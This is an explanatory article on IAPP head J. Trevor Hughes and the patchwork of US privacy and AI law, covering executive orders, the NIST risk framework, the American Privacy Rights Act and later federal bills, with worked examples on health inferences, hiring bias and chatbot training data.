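# J. Trevor Hughes on United States AI policy and the absence of federal law

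## Who Hughes is and how the United States regulates AI and privacy

J. Trevor Hughes is president and chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the largest association of people who work in privacy and AI governance. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organization manages the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Hughes has dealt with American technology law for more than twenty years, initially for online advertisers. His remarks on AI concern the United States, which has no general federal law on AI or privacy. Companies that use AI there are instead subject to older statutes and state laws, and there is also a good deal of voluntary guidance.

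### From online advertising to the IAPP

Hughes has a law degree from the University of Maine, where he is also an adjunct professor, according to the IAPP's *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*. He was a privacy attorney at a technology company in Andover, Massachusetts, when the IAPP recruited him around 2002. The association then had 300 members, a volunteer board and no headquarters, as he recalled about twenty years later in Business NH Magazine's *After 25 years, IAPP leader sees demand skyrocketing*.

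For several years he had a second job as executive director of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a group of online companies that wrote self-regulatory programs for targeted advertising. He also led its coalition of bulk email companies, later called the Email Sender and Provider Coalition, and represented it on a panel at a 2003 forum on spam held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. He was still the NAI's director when he spoke at the FTC's *Tracking, Targeting, & Technology* (2007), a public meeting on advertising based on tracking people's behavior online.

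Hughes testified to Congress in those years as an advocate. In May 2003 he asked a Senate committee for a federal law against spam. Twenty-eight states already had spam laws, with differing standards and definitions, and Hughes complained in *Senate Hearing 108-968* that this "crazy quilt" made compliance needlessly complex. He wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. He backed the CAN-SPAM Act, a bill that would set one national standard and leave enforcement to the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers.

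He opposed a private right of action, which lets a person sue an organization for breaking a law instead of waiting for a regulator to act. He argued that spammers hide and that individuals lack the money and technical skill to trace them. Utah's statute let people sue, and he said one law firm there had filed hundreds of class actions against well-known brands rather than spammers. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December. It overrode most state rules on commercial email and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

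Hughes made a similar case about spyware in May 2005, when four states had spyware laws and legislatures were considering more than thirty bills. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1090*, he again asked for a preemptive federal law, which Congress never passed. He wanted it to target fraud and deception, whatever the technology. He said rules about particular tools would push bad actors to new tools and leave honest companies with the burden of compliance.

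Hughes was then speaking for his member companies about other technologies, so the testimony is weak evidence of what he thinks about AI. Some of the reasoning would not apply to AI, because a spammer is hard to find, while a bank or employer that uses an algorithm to help reject someone is easy to identify. The complaint about clashing state standards applies much better, and companies now make it about state AI laws.

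### What the IAPP sells, and what "policy neutral" means

Hughes was still the IAPP's president and chief executive in May 2026, according to V2 Security's conference program *A call for privacy* (2026). The association has grown a great deal under him. One version of an IAPP page reports more than 90,000 members in 155 countries, while another lists "100,000+ Professionals", which may include people who are not members.

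Those people pay for membership, training, conferences and exams. The IAPP's best-known products are its professional certificates, three in privacy and a newer one in AI governance. Its 2024 revenue was $71.3 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. Of that, 89 percent came from "program services", the heading for what the association does for its members and customers. The filings do not separate training and exams from dues and events.

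New laws bring the IAPP business. The clearest example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The IAPP's program revenue rose from $27.6 million in 2017 to $49.1 million in 2019. Around the end of 2018, Hughes told Computerworld that membership had grown from about 25,000 to 45,000 in under two years, and he named the GDPR as a key driver. He expected a US privacy law to have a similar effect. He told Business NH Magazine that a national law would be "a massive catalyst for growth and change" and would bring the IAPP significant growth because "we will train and upskill those people". He projected that the world would need 1.5 to 2.5 million privacy professionals within five to ten years, at least twenty times the IAPP's membership at the time.

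The IAPP nevertheless calls itself policy neutral. The fullest explanation is in *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, the accounting firm Grant Thornton's copy of an IAPP background note from about 2018: the association does not lobby or take positions on privacy policy, and it gives a platform to people who disagree. Hughes told Computerworld that he does not go to legislatures "to testify or to push forward a position". He did testify to the Senate in 2003 and 2005, but for the NAI. Neutrality also suits the membership, which includes regulators as well as the companies they regulate. In February the IAPP (2026) announced a board with a chair from the software company Workday, a vice chair from General Motors and a new director from OpenAI.

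The IAPP's neutrality has one fairly large exception. The background note allows it to take positions that serve its mission to "define, support and improve the privacy profession". A call for companies to hire and certify more AI governance staff would fall within that mission, even if it also increased the IAPP's exam sales.

Hughes more often describes laws and the gaps between them than campaigns for a bill, and readers can check those descriptions against the statutes. His forecasts of how many trained people the world will need deserve more suspicion. The commercial interest gives him a reason to stress how much organizations have to do, but it does not obviously lead him to prefer one federal law over fifty state ones, since both create work for compliance staff. Columns by IAPP employees, which the association publishes under a note about its neutrality, are evidence of their writers'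 views, not his.

### The kinds of law that apply

The American approach has traditionally favored self-regulation by the market over government intervention, as Kibby, Sentinella and Hilton, in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, observe in their overview for the IAPP. What federal law there is on personal data goes sector by sector:

- The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 protects medical records held by insurers, most health providers and the contractors that handle data for them.
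- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs reports that lenders, insurers and employers use to judge people. It requires reasonable care over accuracy and lets people dispute errors.

These laws also differ in who can enforce them and how far they preempt state law. A person can sue under the credit reporting law but not under HIPAA or COPPA. HIPAA allows stricter state privacy rules, while the CAN-SPAM Act preempts most state rules about commercial email.

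A comprehensive privacy law, such as the GDPR, is a single statute that covers personal data across most of the economy. Congress has never passed one, and a serious attempt in 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed. California passed the first state law of this kind in 2018, and by the end of 2025 nineteen states had one, or twenty counting Florida's, which is aimed mainly at very large technology companies. Most of these laws let people see, correct and delete their data and refuse its sale. Most also exempt smaller businesses. Nearly all leave enforcement to the state. California's is the main exception, and it lets individuals sue only over data breaches.

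General consumer protection law supplements the privacy statutes. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. It also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has made clear that its powers extend to AI, as Kibby and colleagues note. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these bans. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating an earlier FTC order.

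States have their own consumer protection laws, which can work alongside their privacy laws. In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 attorneys general over its collection and sharing of drivers' data. In *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, treats the case as proof that privacy statutes strengthen consumer protection enforcement.

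Civil rights law also applies to AI indirectly. Federal statutes forbid discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, and an employer that rejects people because of their race or disability breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. The usual difficulty is proving discrimination, because an applicant may never learn that software scored the application, let alone how.

Rules written specifically for AI are newer and, at the federal level, weaker. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It does not bind private companies directly, and a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), unless a contract or another law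 gives the standards legal effect.

Binding AI law comes mostly from the states. Colorado passed the first broad law, on discrimination by algorithms, but has since delayed and replaced it. California has passed a series of narrower laws. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models. In *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that these laws treat each model as a finished product to be reviewed at set points in its development.

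### One app, many rules

A shopping app might infer from a woman's purchases of sugar-free food and foot cream that she probably has diabetes, and show her advertisements for glucose monitors, even if she never told anyone about her health. How federal law treats that guess depends mostly on who holds the data and what they do with it, though most people would call it medical information.

| Federal law | Does it reach the app? | What would change the answer |
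|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | No. The company is not an insurer or a health provider | A contract to handle patient data for a hospital |
| COPPA | No. The user is an adult | A child under 13 using an app aimed at children |
| FCRA | No. The guess only selects advertisements | Sale of the guess to an insurer deciding whether to cover her |
| FTC Act | Yes, but it forbids only deceptive or unfair conduct | A promise in the privacy policy never to infer health conditions |
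| Americans with Disabilities Act | No. The app makes no decision about a job | An employer that buys the guess and rejects her because of it |

Under federal law, then, the company can probably make the guess and use it for advertising, so long as it does not mislead her.

State law can reverse that result. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from ordinary data, including by machine learning. The company would need her consent to infer a health condition unless the inference was necessary for a service she asked for, and she could sue if it went ahead without her consent. Colorado's privacy rules also treat an inferred health condition as sensitive. Virginia's privacy law protects data that reveals a health "diagnosis", and a company could argue that a guess based on her purchases is not one. In a state with no such law, she would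 again have to rely on general consumer protection law.

The AI-specific rules add little here. No executive order binds the company, the NIST framework is optional, and the state laws on powerful models apply to the firms that build them. A law like the one Colorado passed in 2024 would apply only if someone used the guess to make an important decision about her, such as whether to give her a loan or a job.

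### Hughes's remarks on AI law

Hughes's known remarks on this legal patchwork come mainly from a May 2023 interview with the trade publication InformationWeek, an IAPP essay from about autumn 2023 called "The time to professionalize AI governance is now", and an April 2024 appearance on the New York Times podcast "Hard Fork". This incomplete record covers about a year, ends just before Colorado passed its AI law, and so far contains no comment by Hughes on that law, the Biden order or the NIST framework. He speaks at several conferences a year and may well have discussed all three.

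## The 2023 executive order, the NIST framework and federal policy since 2025

In May 2023 Hughes expected companies to govern AI largely by themselves for a while, because the law had not caught up. "We do not have comprehensive AI legislation in the United States," he said in InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?*, adding that no other country had it either. He was right, since China had rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes but no general AI statute, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

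Hughes said that even with such laws, industry would have to assess risks and share information to work out best practices. Until the laws passed, he wanted companies to follow ethical principles by reducing harm, checking for discriminatory outcomes and making sure that their training data was broad and free of racism and misogyny. He was reluctant to call AI an existential threat and worried more that fake material would further erode trust in news and politics before the 2024 presidential election.

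This was close to the self-regulation he had once run for online advertisers. What he added was an argument about staff.

### Rules need people

On May 10, 2023 the IAPP (2023) launched an AI Governance Center to train and certify people for this work, with advisers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and NIST. Hughes told Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) that there were plenty of AI frameworks and principles but fewer tools and structures inside organizations to apply them. A week later, in Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* (2023), he called an AI bill of rights, risk frameworks and research centers essential, "but none of it means anything" without people to do the work. He very likely had NIST's risk framework in mind, since it had been published that January.

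Hughes made the case at length in "The time to professionalize AI governance is now", which the IAPP lists among his contributions for 2023. In it, he refers to a Canadian code of practice for generative AI as a proposal. Canada published the proposal in August 2023 and the final code on September 27, so he probably wrote the essay in late August or September, a month or two before President Biden signed the executive order on AI.

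Hughes's main evidence in the IAPP essay is the GDPR, which required many organizations to appoint a qualified person to oversee data protection. Demand for them grew far faster than supply. Companies were still catching up on compliance long after the law took effect, and Hughes thought the world still lacked tens of thousands of privacy staff. He expected AI to require hundreds of thousands of people "in short order", and he called it inexcusable to wait for new statutes before training them. Privacy, security and compliance staff could fill part of the gap with extra training.

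He also wanted what older professions have, such as a shared body of knowledge, recognized certificates and codes of conduct. Governments could help by requiring organizations to name responsible, qualified people. His American example was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. It required federal agencies to specify officials responsible for AI and to train them. Trump's later revocation of Biden's order did not affect it.

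### What Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies. To reach private companies, he relied on powers Congress had already granted.

The main duty on companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about:

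- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and how they secured them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior, such as help with biological weapons

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

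A company had to report its test results, but it did not have to pass the tests or wait for approval before releasing a model. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those rules would be issued under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

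The order gave NIST much of the technical work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and a generative AI companion to its risk framework. The Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water. White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. This could have made some voluntary advice binding, but no general mandate followed before Trump revoked the order.

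The order was weaker on consumer protection because its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the FTC. Biden could encourage those regulators to act but did not order them to.

AI makes it easier to infer sensitive facts about people and act on them, as when a shopping app guesses that a customer has diabetes. The order recognized this problem, but the remedies in its privacy section applied to the government. The White House budget office had to review how agencies buy and use personal data from commercial brokers. NIST had to write guidance on differential privacy, a technique that adds calculated noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. The National Science Foundation had to support research on similar tools.

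With the order, the White House called on Congress to pass bipartisan privacy legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, welcomed that call as the most important precursor to AI protections for vulnerable people (FPF, 2023). It also expected the order's requirements for government vendors to affect private companies profoundly. That was plausible because, as JD Supra's *Overview of the Executive Order and OMB Memorandum* (2023) explains, the budget office drafted minimum practices for agencies' AI, drawing largely on the NIST framework, and was then to develop a process for applying its rules to federal contracts.

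The IAPP held an AI governance conference in Boston that same week. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, commented on the order for the organization in TechTarget's *AI executive order does not fix need for federal regulation* (2023). She thought it offered guidance that many organizations could follow. Jacqueline Baillet, a lawyer at the wedding-planning company The Knot Worldwide, called the order a good step but said another administration could quickly undo it, and she doubted that relying on it made business sense.

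### A hiring tool under the NIST framework

The NIST framework has a firmer legal basis than Biden's order. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the agency to create it, as IAPP's *NIST's Reva Schwartz on the new AI Risk Management Framework* notes, and specified that it should be voluntary. The framework organizes AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

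Suppose a retailer buys software that scores résumés for store manager jobs and passes the best ones to a recruiter. Under "govern", the retailer makes an executive responsible for the tool, adds the software to a list of all the AI it uses, and requires the legal department to approve any hiring tool before it goes live. It also negotiates a right to test the vendor's product. NIST treats this function as continuous because the other three depend on it.

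"Map" means working out what the tool is for and whom it could hurt. The retailer learns that the vendor trained the software on the résumés of people other chains had promoted, most of them men. Its staff suspect the software penalizes career breaks, which could count against mothers. They also note that rejected applicants will not know that software scored them. The retailer could drop the project at this stage.

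The retailer then moves on to "measure" and runs the tool on 2,000 old applications, half from women. The tool advances 300 of the men and 180 of the women, so women succeed at 60 percent of the men's rate. That is below the 80 percent that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning line for discrimination in hiring. The retailer also checks whether people with high scores turned out to be good managers, because a tool can treat men and women equally and still be useless.

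Under "manage", the retailer acts on the results. The vendor removes career breaks from the score, and in a new test the women's rate is 85 percent of the men's. A recruiter now reviews a sample of rejections, and staff repeat the test every three months. They also agree on a test result at which they would switch the tool off.

That is a sensible process, and a company without a specialist might never think to run the first test. But NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable. The retailer could have recorded the 60 percent, launched the tool anyway and still told customers it used the framework. It would have risked a discrimination suit, but the framework gives rejected applicants no right to see the test.

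In spring 2023, months after NIST published its framework, 42 percent of surveyed IAPP members said their organizations used it to manage AI risk, and 25 percent said theirs used no framework, according to IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024). IAPP members tend to work for organizations that already pay for compliance staff, so the share of all businesses using the NIST framework was probably much lower.

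### Federal policy since January 2025

Baillet's warning came true in under fifteen months, when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It directed his advisers to find actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with that goal, as Hunton's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports. Revoking Biden's order ended its instructions but did not automatically withdraw what agencies had already published.

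Order 14179 also called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. One was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. The administration thus wanted to edit the framework rather than abolish it. The retailer's bias test could remain, since the plan did not call for NIST to drop tests for unlawful discrimination. But the government's main guide to AI risk would no longer mention misinformation, the danger that Hughes had stressed in 2023.

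Trump's next major step was a partial return to oversight. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at hacking than earlier models, and on June 2 the president signed an order on advanced AI and security. The order lets developers give the government access to powerful new models 30 days before release. A draft had set 90 days, which companies rejected as too slow. The order also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury secretary for security flaws that AI uncovers.

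Participation is voluntary, but the policy writer Ethan Cook suggested on the N2K CyberWire podcast episode *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026) that companies seeking federal business might not treat it as optional. Ben Yelin, a law and policy specialist at the University of Maryland, wanted to see the government's classified standards for the reviews before judging how much would change.

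Biden's order required companies to report on their own tests, while Trump's lets the government examine the models of companies that agree. The government had already arranged voluntary testing under Biden, when the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up at NIST after the 2023 order, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

| Part of the 2023 approach | What became of it |
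|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest training runs | Ended. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order |
| NIST framework | Survives as voluntary guidance, because it rests on an act of Congress |
| NIST's companion guide for generative AI | NIST published it in July 2024, and the revocation did not withdraw it |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | The budget office rewrote them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses |
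| Guidance on differential privacy | NIST completed it in March 2025, after the revocation |
| Government testing of advanced models | Continues by agreement. Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Call for a federal privacy law | Congress has not passed one |

The voluntary parts and the government's rules for itself mostly remained in place, but the one significant duty on private developers, reporting to the Commerce Department, ended. A company that had hired staff to prepare those reports no longer needed them for that work, while one that had built its program on the NIST framework could continue it.

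In December 2025 Trump also signed an order against state AI laws. In March 2026 a White House blueprint asked Congress for a single national approach that would displace state laws. The law firm Vorys found wide gaps in the blueprint, including on bias. Another firm, K&L Gates, argued in *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) that expectations for companies were becoming firmer anyway, through agencies, procurement, technical standards and state law.

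Congress remained undecided in December 2026. At a December 2 hearing, members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee suggested that existing law might already be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks, White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Other lawmakers want to go much further than existing law. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the newest proposals would regulate how fast AI develops as well as the models themselves. None has become law, so Hughes's 2023 description of the United States still holds.

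### Hughes after the change of administration

Hughes has made no known public comment on the Biden order, on the NIST framework by name or on Trump's orders. In January 2025 he discussed the future of privacy and AI governance with Julie Brill of Microsoft and two other executives, but the summary in IAPP's *Data Privacy Day 2025* (2025) mentions no executive order.

He came closest in February 2026, when he moderated a panel at the AI Impact Summit in India. "There clearly is a deregulatory mood in the air," he said in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). His evidence was mostly international: the EU was scaling back parts of its AI Act, and the summit series had dropped the word "safety" from its name after the first meeting, in England in 2023. But he noticed that about every second banner at the venue mentioned trust, safety or privacy,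 and he asked whether people had stopped caring about guardrails or had just stopped talking about them. He answered that businesses face risk with or without a law, and so have to respond.

Hughes's reasoning changed between 2023 and 2026, but his recommendation stayed much the same. In the 2023 essay, he argued that laws were coming and organizations needed staff in time to comply with them. By 2026 some of those laws were receding, and he argued that organizations needed to manage the risk anyway. The advice may be sound in both situations, or he may recommend training because he heads a training organization.

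### What trained staff can do without a law

A trained employee at the retailer would probably have found that the tool favored men. But if the head of stores had wanted it running before the holidays, the employee could only have advised against it. A data protection officer under the GDPR is in a stronger position because the law gives the officer direct access to top management and bars the employer from dismissing or penalizing the officer for doing the job. No general American law gives AI governance staff that protection.

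Hughes's point about business risk is strong when harm to others also hurts the company. A firm that leaks customers' data or releases a chatbot that libels people will face complaints, so it has good reason to pay someone to prevent those harms. The point is much weaker when the injured person never finds out.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, made this objection on a panel Hughes moderated. Her example was hiring software, where bias is so hard to prove that she wanted compulsory disclosure and impact assessments. Hughes called it a great example of a clear harm where more regulation might help. Because he was moderating, his remark was not clearly an endorsement, but it was a significant concession. Staff can run the test, but a law may still be needed to get the result to the person it concerns.

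The GDPR example also only partly supports Hughes's argument. It shows that training people takes time and that starting late causes problems. But by his own account, demand for qualified people surged after regulators required organizations to appoint them. Europe adopted the law two years before it took effect, and many organizations were still unprepared when it did. This suggests that legal duties create most of the jobs and that appeals to prepare early have little effect.

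Some evidence supports Hughes's view. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), 77 percent of organizations said they were working on AI governance, although the United States had no general AI law. Some were presumably preparing for the EU's law.

The IAPP also had a financial interest in AI governance. On October 2, 2023, within weeks of the essay, it put its AI governance course on sale. In the announcement, IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023), Hughes cited the association's own finding that 60 percent of organizations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, but only 20 percent had a designated professional. "We need to close this workforce gap," he said. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 60 percent includes organizations that had not yet set up the function and would not be expected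 to have a professional assigned to it.

People close to the IAPP have raised doubts too. The privacy lawyer Omer Tene, a friend of Hughes, once suggested that privacy and AI should not mix as much as Hughes wanted, according to a column from the IAPP (2025) whose writer thinks events have since proved Hughes right. In *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections*, an IAPP board member writing in a personal capacity as incbetter (2026) says privacy teams have taken on AI governance partly because their own status and budgets seem to be waning. In September 2026, three years after the course went on sale, Casovan was still asking in *AI Governance Skills Framework* who AI governance professionals are and whether every organization needs an AI governance manager. New professions often define themselves as they develop, but these open questions are awkward for a body that was already certifying people.

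The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that the Trump and Biden administrations, which had nothing to gain from the IAPP's sales and disagreed about most of AI policy, both thought someone in each agency should be answerable for AI. In 2020 Trump ordered agencies to name officials responsible for it. Biden's order required chief AI officers, and Trump's budget office kept them in 2025 while discarding much else. None of these policies required anyone to hold a certificate. This history is good support for Hughes's basic claim that rules need people, but much weaker support for his forecast of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

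## The 2024 federal privacy bill and the claim that AI law needs privacy law first

On April 7, 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). President Biden had called for a comprehensive privacy law of this kind in 2023. Hughes discussed the draft on the April 12 episode of the podcast "Hard Fork", *A.I.'s Data Wall + a Surprise Privacy Bill*, which the IAPP publicized to its members. The episode's machine-made transcript garbles some names, but his argument is clear.

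### Why Hughes thought Congress was ready

Hughes began by saying that the United States was the only member of the G20 group of large economies without a national privacy law. By his count, 137 countries had such laws, which covered 79 percent of the world's population.

He then turned to other bills Congress wanted to pass. He said people had recognized that with AI "you can't go too much further unless you've got baseline privacy legislation". He thought the same was true of children's online safety and of TikTok, the video app that Congress was trying to make its Chinese owner sell. When a host summarized this as privacy law being a prerequisite for the rest, Hughes called it "absolutely right".

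The G20 claim is correct if India counts as having a privacy law. India passed one in August 2023 but had not yet brought it into force. India and the United States together have about 22 percent of the world's people, so a count that excluded both could not reach Hughes's 79 percent. Without India, his figure falls to about 61 percent. His figures also give Saudi Arabia's law the same weight as Germany's. They show that the United States was unusual in having no statute, but they do not measure how well any country protects people.

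A week earlier, he and his colleagues had told 5,000 people at the IAPP's annual conference that there was no chance of a national law that year. The draft changed his mind because its sponsors came from both parties and both chambers and had compromised on three old disputes: preemption, the right to sue, and contract terms that send customers to private arbitration instead of court. Cantwell had stood in the way of a similar bill in 2022, partly over those issues. Hughes doubted that the sponsors would use political capital on a bill that could not pass, and he thought this one "might have legs".

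### What the April draft would have done

APRA would have covered most businesses and nonprofits that decide how to use personal data. Hughes estimated that just under 90,000 companies were big enough to be covered, including carmakers, banks and retailers. The IAPP would also have had to comply. He described the small-business exemption as based on revenue, with a limit of $40 million a year. But the bill's later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), also denied the exemption to companies that sold personal data, or that used data on more than 200,000 people for anything beyond providing and billing for what those people had requested. Even a tiny app would have had to comply if it sold its users' locations, so Hughes's estimate was too low if he counted by revenue alone.

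Hughes called data minimization a core theme of the draft. His example was a newsletter, whose publisher needs a subscriber's email address but not her household income. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), the draft would have let a company use personal data only as far as necessary to provide what the customer had asked for, to send her a message she would expect, or to serve one of fifteen listed purposes. The company could not add a purpose by mentioning it in a privacy policy.

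People could see, correct, delete and export their data, and companies generally had 30 days to respond. They could also opt out of targeted advertising. A company needed express consent before passing on sensitive data, such as health information or a precise location.

The FTC and the states would have enforced the law, and individuals could have sued over some violations, including the release of sensitive data without consent. Hughes called the right to sue "brand-new" at the federal level. A general privacy right of this kind was new, though the Fair Credit Reporting Act already let people sue. In 2003, Hughes had opposed a right to sue over spam, but he described this one without objecting to it.

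The draft bill would have preempted much of California's general privacy law, but it had many exceptions and would have spared state laws on health privacy, employee privacy and general consumer protection. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which covers a shopping app that guesses a customer has diabetes, would probably have survived.

The draft also contained some AI law. It banned the use of personal data to discriminate against protected groups. It let people opt out of algorithms that helped make important decisions about them, such as those on housing, jobs and credit. It also required companies with more than $250 million in revenue and large amounts of data to assess their algorithms for possible harm.

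### Training a chatbot on customer messages

Suppose a furniture retailer has saved two million emails and chats from customers and wants to use them to train a chatbot. Under the June text of the bill, the messages are personal data because they contain names and order numbers. The retailer may use a message to answer the customer who wrote it. Using it to train a chatbot is harder to justify, because the customer wrote only to get help with a late sofa.

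The bill's other permitted purposes include fraud prevention, market research and some advertising, but not AI training. The retailer's best route is a provision that lets a company de-identify data it collected lawfully, meaning change it so that it no longer identifies anyone, and developing a product is an allowed reason for doing so. The bill does not cover de-identified data, so the retailer could train on the result.

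Removing names and order numbers is easy, but a customer who writes that she is the only midwife on a particular island has still identified herself. If the retailer could reasonably link the message to her, the bill would still apply, and training on the message would probably be illegal. Asking for her consent would not solve the problem, because where the bill requires consent, the retailer must also follow the minimization rule.

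Another customer mentions a back injury when asking about mattresses, which makes the message sensitive health data. The retailer could hire an AI company to process the message under the retailer's instructions. To let the AI company train its own models on it, the retailer would need both the customer's express consent and a permitted purpose, and no permitted purpose obviously fits.

But the bill excluded most public posts and other information that anyone can find online, even on sites that require an account. Earlier in the same "Hard Fork" episode, the hosts discussed a report that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. APRA would have left most training of that kind to copyright law.

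### "I don't see any major holes"

Hughes thought little in the draft was "not already a good business practice". He did not expect significant extra costs for most organizations, though he said tougher enforcement would make mistakes riskier. He compared the law to the wiring code behind an office wall, which keeps people safe without their having to think about it. When a host asked about gaps, he said he saw no major ones and called the bill as complete as any in 25 years.

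Companies don't always follow good practice. A publisher that asks newsletter subscribers about their income probably does so because advertisers pay for the answer, and it would have lost that money under the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce clearly expected the bill to affect businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chamber objected to the algorithm rules, the advertising opt-out and the right to sue, and wanted the bill to displace more state law.

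Privacy advocates had the opposite complaint. Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted Congress to let states pass stronger laws, to allow private lawsuits and to limit data sharing with the government, according to IAPP's *APRA should be a floor for privacy rights* (2024). California's privacy agency also wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. It warned that APRA might displace rules it was drafting to let people keep their data from being used to train automated decision systems.

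The government exemption is the most awkward point for Hughes. The host had asked whether Congress was avoiding anything that other countries' privacy laws commonly include. APRA exempted government bodies, while the GDPR applies to most of them. Hughes was speaking within days of the draft's release, so he may simply have answered quickly. But the gap still matters to some lawmakers. On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a bill to let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it treats their data (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026).

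### How the bill failed

Hughes had wondered whether lawmakers would treat APRA "like a Christmas tree" and add other measures to it, such as rules on children's privacy and AI. They added a section on children in May. But the version McMorris Rodgers formally introduced on June 25 no longer included the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the algorithm assessments or the opt-out from automated decisions.

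Those cuts were meant to attract Republicans, but they led civil rights groups to withdraw their support. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and dozens of other organizations asked the committee considering the bill to postpone its vote. Their complaint does not contradict what Hughes said in April, because the draft he praised still had the provisions they wanted.

The cuts did not win over House Republican leaders either. Majority Leader Steve Scalise still objected to the right to sue, and the committee cancelled its June 27 session on the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *American Privacy Rights Act*. The bill expired in January 2025 without a vote on the House floor.

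Hughes misjudged APRA's chances, as many others did. At an April hearing, every witness agreed that the bill was the best chance of getting a privacy law. Its failure also counts somewhat against his view of how privacy law and AI law are related. He expected a privacy law to clear the way for AI rules, but the sponsors dropped their AI rules to try to save the privacy law.

### Federal privacy bills in 2025 and 2026

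House Republicans formed a working group in February 2025 to try again. Its bill, the SECURE Data Act, was introduced in the House on April 22, 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, IAPP). A companion bill introduced the same day covers financial data (S&P Global, 2026).

| | APRA draft, April 2024 | APRA bill, June 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data a company may use | What a requested service or a listed purpose requires | Much the same | What the company's own disclosed purposes require |
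| Rules on algorithms | Opt-out from important decisions, assessments by large companies, ban on discriminatory uses of data | None of these | Opt-out from profiling used in decisions with legal effects |
| Right to sue | For some violations | For some violations | No |
| State privacy laws | Displaced, with many exceptions | Displaced, with exceptions | Displaced |

The change to data minimization matters a lot for AI. Under the 2026 bill, the furniture retailer would no longer have to show that the customer's own request required it to train automated systems on messages. It could instead state in its privacy notice that it uses messages for training. It would still need consent to process sensitive data, and it could use only what was "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for training.

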